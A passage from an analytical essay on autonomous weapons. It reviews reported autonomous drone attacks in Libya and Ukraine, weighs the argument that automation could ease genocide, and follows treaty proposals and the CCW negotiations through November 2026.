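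The manufacturer, STM, said that an operator carries out all of the drone's missions. Before the UN report appeared, however, STM had advertised "both autonomous and manual modes", as the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) noted in 2023. A Turkish official, Demir, also rejected the panel's account and said that the Turkish system has a clear procedure for giving the final order, according to TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*. The Future of Life Institute's *Real-Life Technologies that Prove Autonomous Weapons are Already Here* called the drone "a Slaughterbot" and stressed its face-recognition software. This goes well beyond the evidence, because nothing in the panel's account suggests that anyone used face recognition in Libya, and the targets it described were troops and convoys.

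Evidence from Ukraine is newer and more detailed. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) summarises a June 2026 *New Scientist* report on a test two years earlier, in which drones were set to destroy anything in a given area. Ten drones reportedly cut their communications near Chasiv Yar, searched for targets and killed Russian soldiers with no human involved in the final decision. *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers* (Tyson, 2026) quotes a drone maker as saying, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." This account of the test comes from one man, the drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that Kyiv has not confirmed it and officially fields no such weapons.

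If the account is true, the weapon selected targets by location. At a front line emptied of civilians, this may identify enemy soldiers fairly well. In a district where nearly everyone belongs to one community, it would target that community without having to recognise anyone's ethnicity. Artillery can already destroy such a district, so the new danger is mainly that so few people could carry out the attack.

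The strongest evidence of civilian deaths comes from Zaporizhzhia, where a Russian drone killed a 19-year-old student and two men at a petrol station on 6 July 2026. Ukrainian investigators told the *New York Times* that the drone had no antenna and was flying in a group of about six, none of which was sending radio signals. An operator had apparently sent it towards the petrol station, where it was meant to select its final target, perhaps a propane tank (Meduza, *NYT*, 2026). The investigators could read its object-recognition code because it was unencrypted (Katola, *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, 2026).

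The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that the drone exploded near the station, while Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) reports that it hit a wall and its wreckage killed the three people. The missing antenna is good evidence that nobody was steering the drone. But a drone flying to fixed coordinates wouldn't need an antenna either, so the claim that this one selected a target depends mostly on its code, which was described by officials from one side in the war. The journalists saw the wreckage of two similar drones, but their article did not show the one involved in the deaths. On the published evidence, this was an autonomous weapon searching for objects, and the victims happened to be nearby.

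Former Ukrainian defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov has said that Ukraine is testing AI systems in occupied Crimea that select their own targets. No deaths have been reported, and most machine vision on both sides still only locks onto a target that an operator has chosen. Ukrainian officers said in October 2026 that people decide on lethal force, but developers warned that autonomous weapons were getting close, according to Radio Slobodna Evropa's *Ukrajina testira dronove s umjetnom inteligencijom*.

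Human pilots have carried out far more of the documented drone attacks on civilians than autonomous drones have. In May 2025 a UN commission of inquiry found that Russian drone operators, who could see their victims on video, had killed almost 150 civilians around Kherson in less than a year. The commission called the killings crimes against humanity.

The war in Sudan has come closest to combining drones with ethnic killing. In 2023, fighters of the Rapid Support Forces (RSF) and allied militias massacred members of the Masalit ethnic group in El Geneina, often after asking them which group they belonged to. In September 2025, a drone attack that local groups blamed on the RSF killed more than 70 people at a mosque in El Fasher. In El Geneina, gunmen selected the victims by ethnicity, and reports of the mosque attack did not describe an autonomous weapon.

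Russell's warning remains a forecast, because no publicly documented autonomous attack has selected people by ethnicity or politics. Chinese police have had technology that sorts people by ethnicity, but it was not connected to a weapon. The drones in Ukraine apparently could attack autonomously, but they looked for objects or for anything in an area.

### Would automation make genocide easier?

Belgian colonial officials in Rwanda introduced identity cards that stated each holder's ethnic group, and in 1994 killers at roadblocks demanded to see them. They also killed some Hutu they mistook for Tutsi. The cards identified people's ethnic group more reliably than face-analysis software would in Russell's scenario. The political scientist Scott Straus estimated that between 175,000 and 210,000 people took part in the violence. Using Lee's figure of 850,000 dead, that is only four or five victims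 for each participant.

Organisers of genocide have seldom run short of the people Russell expects autonomy to replace. When the commander of a German police battalion offered his men the chance to stay out of a massacre of Jews at Józefów in Poland in 1942, only about a dozen out of nearly 500 accepted at once. Mass killing has also sometimes needed few killers. A few dozen SS men and about a hundred guards ran the Treblinka camp and murdered more than 800,000 people there, but they depended on thousands of others to register the victims, round them up and drive the trains. Drones that kill people where they live would make much of that work unnecessary too.

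Nazi leaders had plenty of volunteers, but they turned from shooting to gas partly because the shootings were wearing down the men who carried them out. This partly supports Russell. For a government with a loyal militia and a frightened or hostile population, autonomous weapons would make genocide faster and perhaps easier to hide, but such a government could already commit genocide without them. They would make more difference to a small group with money but few followers, if it could obtain them in large numbers.

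Autonomous weapons might make the most difference to rulers who want to kill political opponents, because soldiers ordered to attack their fellow citizens sometimes refuse. During the Moscow coup of August 1991, members of the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. A ruler with autonomous weapons would not need such a unit to agree, although somebody would still have to compile the list of opponents and launch the weapons.

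## Proposed bans and the treaty talks, 2014 to November 2026

Every killing that Russell warns about is already a crime. In war, such killings of civilians break the rule of distinction, whatever the attacker's reason. The 1948 Genocide Convention also applies in peacetime, and obliges states to prevent genocide as well as punish it. A 1946 UN resolution had mentioned political groups, but the convention's drafters left them out after the Soviet Union and several other governments objected.

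Persecution is the crime against humanity most relevant to political victims. The statute of the International Criminal Court defines it as severely depriving people of basic rights because they belong to a particular group, including a political group. Prosecutors must also show a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. A ruler's drone attacks on members of a banned party would probably meet that test. But unlike genocide, crimes against humanity are not covered by a general treaty on prevention, and states plan to negotiate one only in 2028 and 2029.

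These laws apply to any weapon, but courts mostly enforce them after the victims are dead. In November 2026 the International Court of Justice found that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya, nine years after the army drove most of them out of the country. Autonomous weapons might make intent easier to prove, because a target profile that specified ethnicity would be unusually clear evidence, if investigators could recover it and find out who had loaded it. A weapons treaty could add a rule that applies earlier, when a company is making or selling the weapons, before anyone has decided to kill with them.

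### Would a ban work?

Russell bases his proposed ban on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which he credits with keeping large quantities of chemical weapons off the market. Its members may not make, stockpile or sell chemical weapons, and inspectors visit their chemical plants. By July 2023 they had destroyed all their declared stockpiles, and no company openly sells chemical shells by the hundred thousand. But the treaty did not stop Syria, which joined in 2013 and went on gassing its own citizens, and it can't stop a determined group from making a small amount of poison.

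Scharre objected in 2017 that a ban would not stop terrorists. He is right about small attacks, but Russell had already accepted that amateurs would build a few weapons even under a ban. The comparison with chemical weapons has a more serious weakness, which is that sarin has no civilian use, while cameras, small drones and object-recognition software are sold everywhere, and armies now buy piloted drones by the million. Sometimes a piloted drone differs from an autonomous one only in its software, which an inspector can't see from the outside.

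A government planning to kill a minority would presumably stay out of the treaty or break it. If it had no arms industry of its own, a ban could still help by cutting off its suppliers, so it is very important that exporting countries join. The UN's embargo on arms to armed groups in Darfur, in place since 2004, has not stopped the RSF from obtaining drones. Russell wants to stop factories from making the weapons at all, which ought to work better than an embargo on one region, but only if the main manufacturing countries agree.

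Scharre also doubted that a ban would necessarily cover the drones in "Slaughterbots". The definition that governments accepted in September 2026 partly supports that doubt, because it excludes attacks in which the people in charge choose both the specific targets and the timing. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair of the talks explained that the definition still covers a system that chooses its own targets from a category. It would therefore cover a weapon sent to kill any member of an ethnic group. The film's students are a harder case, because the attackers apparently chose them individually. The drones still determine when they have found each student, so the definition probably covers them, but a government that wanted to keep such a weapon could argue that it does not.

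### Where to draw the line

A ban on all autonomous weapons would cover those that target people by ethnic or political group. It would also outlaw the antimissile systems that protect warships, so few governments would accept it. The 2015 open letter called for a narrower ban on *offensive* autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. This would still cover a swarm launched at a minority. However, governments would disagree about how much control is meaningful, and most describe their own weapons as defensive.

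In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross proposes prohibiting autonomous weapons that a person's presence can trigger, or "the target profile of which otherwise represents one or more persons". The ban would cover weapons that target soldiers as well as those that target civilians.

The Red Cross wording would cover group targeting more completely than a clause about ethnicity could, because nobody would have to prove why the attacker chose those people. If a treaty prohibited only ethnic target profiles, an attacker could select people by style of dress or from a list of social media accounts and deny that ethnicity had anything to do with it.

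The ICRC gives three reasons and does not mention genocide in any of them. It finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons would not put civilians, wounded soldiers and soldiers trying to surrender at serious risk. It expects police forces to adopt the weapons, although human rights law allows force only when absolutely necessary. Its third reason, the closest to Russell's, is that governments and armed groups may acquire or modify the weapons in ways that make violations of international criminal law worse.

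The prohibition would not cover a weapon that targeted only vehicles, even if every vehicle on the road belonged to families fleeing the same massacre. The ICRC's second clause would close most of this gap by limiting autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries troops for a while, which a weapon might hit after it has returned to its normal route. Neither clause would affect a system like Lavender, which produces names for officers to approve.

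Participants in a 2019 meeting in Boston discussed a narrower rule that would set a minimum size and explosive payload for autonomous weapons. The St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 was a precedent. In it, a group of mostly European powers gave up exploding projectiles lighter than 400 grams. Exploding bullets added little to what ordinary bullets could do except injure soldiers more horribly, whereas heavier shells had other military uses. A modern minimum would ban weapons the size of a tin of shoe polish but still allow autonomous tanks, aircraft and submarines.

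Russell considers this rule better than nothing but far from ideal. It would remove the weapons that best fit his argument about scalability, and military powers could accept it without giving up their larger projects. But it would permit larger weapons that hunt people, including people of a chosen ethnicity, as well as Kallenborn's hypothetical swarm of 10,000 heavily armed drones. Its practical advantage over the other rules is that inspectors can check compliance by weighing a drone.

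### The talks in Geneva

According to the United Nations' *Final report* (2017), the talks were informal until December 2016, when members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons set up the Group of Governmental Experts. By 2019 the group had agreed on eleven guiding principles, including that people remain responsible for what the weapons do. A review conference in 2021 failed to agree to start negotiating a treaty.

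In 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the president of the ICRC called on states to conclude a treaty by the end of 2026. The CCW's members instead told their group of experts to draft "elements of an instrument" and left open whether it would be binding. By March 2026 the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, was saying states would realistically miss Guterres's deadline, according to ThePrint.

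The United States voted for the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023 but has since turned against negotiations. It argues that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians and that nobody has shown a need for new legal limits. Russia's position is similar. At a September 2026 meeting, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, its delegate said there were no "convincing arguments" for further restrictions and wanted each state to decide for itself how to keep weapons under human control.

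China said in 2018 that it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but not on developing them, and it defined them so narrowly that few real weapons would qualify. In September 2026 it asked only for a "mutually acceptable mandate". Britain argued in 2015 that existing law was sufficient. It now praises the talks and wants to preserve the consensus they have reached, but it did not ask for a treaty at the September meeting.

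Turkey, home of the company that makes the Kargu-2, told the group that its work should not become a step towards a binding instrument. But Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) counts 130 countries in favour of one. Support for negotiating from the experts' draft has also grown. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025) describes a joint statement by 42 states in September 2025, and by August 2026 the campaigners counted more than 70 states prepared to negotiate.

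### What the experts agreed in September 2026

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. In den Bosch called it "a monumental result". Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the director of Stop Killer Robots accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text.

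An earlier draft, the *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), does not mention ethnicity, religion, political groups or weapons of mass destruction. It prohibits attacks on civilians, which the law of war already prohibits. It also calls on states to take measures against "unintended bias, including bias in data sets". That clause would cover a weapon that kills more members of a minority because its designers trained it badly, but not one whose owner set it to kill that minority, because that bias is intended.

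The adopted report seems to take the same approach. 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report based on the UN documents, lists measures against bias in data and AI models and against people's tendency to trust machines too much. The article mentions no rule on choosing targets by ethnicity or politics. During the final week, Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) urged states to keep the references to bias and to extend the prohibitions to weapons that target people. States did not meet the second request, which Human Rights Watch had been willing to leave for later negotiations.

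The experts came closer to Russell's concerns on scale. In their report, they ask states to limit the size, area and duration of an operation and the types of target. An army that followed this advice could not release a hundred thousand drones to search a city for people until the drones ran out of power. But the advice is mainly useful to armies that already intend to obey the law.

A provision on manufacturing would have mattered more to his case for controlling supply. Under the December draft, states "shall refrain from manufacturing, otherwise acquiring, stockpiling, or transferring" autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the law of war. On 3 September, In den Bosch removed a paragraph that, according to Austria, dealt with manufacturing and other issues. In the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he explains that some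 delegations thought "shall" sounded like a treaty, and that "should" might have weakened existing obligations. He said the paragraph could return in future negotiations. Armenia also regretted that the text did not address technology transfers or the risk of weapons ending up in the wrong hands.

The CCW covers wars between states and, for members that have accepted a 2001 amendment, civil wars. It does not cover riots or other internal unrest, and better drafting of the elements would not change that. A protocol that regulated only the use of autonomous weapons would therefore hardly apply to a government that used them against dissidents in peacetime. A ban on making and selling them could still help, because it would apply before anyone used them.

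### The review conference of November 2026

On 29 October a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to call on the CCW's members to start negotiating an instrument. 日本時事新聞 lists the opponents as the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus, and reports that China abstained. The Assembly can pass resolutions by majority, but it can't order the CCW's members to negotiate, and their own conference needed consensus.

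The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Russia immediately blocked the agenda in a dispute over the rights of observers, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026), and the members never adopted one. Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots published its count in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. This figure is lower than the 163 votes in New York in October partly because a state could vote for negotiations without saying that the result should be binding.

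The United States proposed a five-year process to write a non-binding document, with a first version by the end of 2029 and a report to the next review conference in 2031. It argued governments could revise such a document as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a draft protocol within a year, after 25 days of meetings in 2027. They said delegates should settle the remaining disagreements while negotiating instead of repeating the same discussion.

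After talks that ran into the early hours of 21 November, the members gave the group of experts two more years to write an instrument, again "without prejudging its nature". The group must report in 2028 and recommend whether the instrument should be a binding protocol. It will meet for ten days a year, in 2027 from 1 to 5 March and from 30 August to 3 September. The group also works by consensus, so the United States or Russia could block a recommendation for a protocol.

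The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had "failed to agree to a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the outcome a significant step forward, while Stop Killer Robots called it the lowest common denominator (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). The experts have moved from listing elements to writing a document, but the new mandate omits the word "negotiate", and the earlier argument over whether the rules should be binding is no closer to being settled.

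Supporters of a treaty don't have to wait for consensus. Stop Killer Robots points to Article 8 of the CCW, under which the UN must convene a negotiating conference if a majority of members, now 65, agree to one. By August, 66 members had said they were ready to negotiate from the experts' draft, although some might hesitate to go ahead without the major military powers. States went ahead without the United States, Russia and China on landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, and none of the three joined either treaty. 日本時事新聞 warns that a protocol without those powers would bind Japan and leave its neighbours' weapons unregulated. For Russell's purposes, it would matter more if large arms exporters stayed out, since they could keep supplying the weapons to governments and armed groups that had made no commitments.
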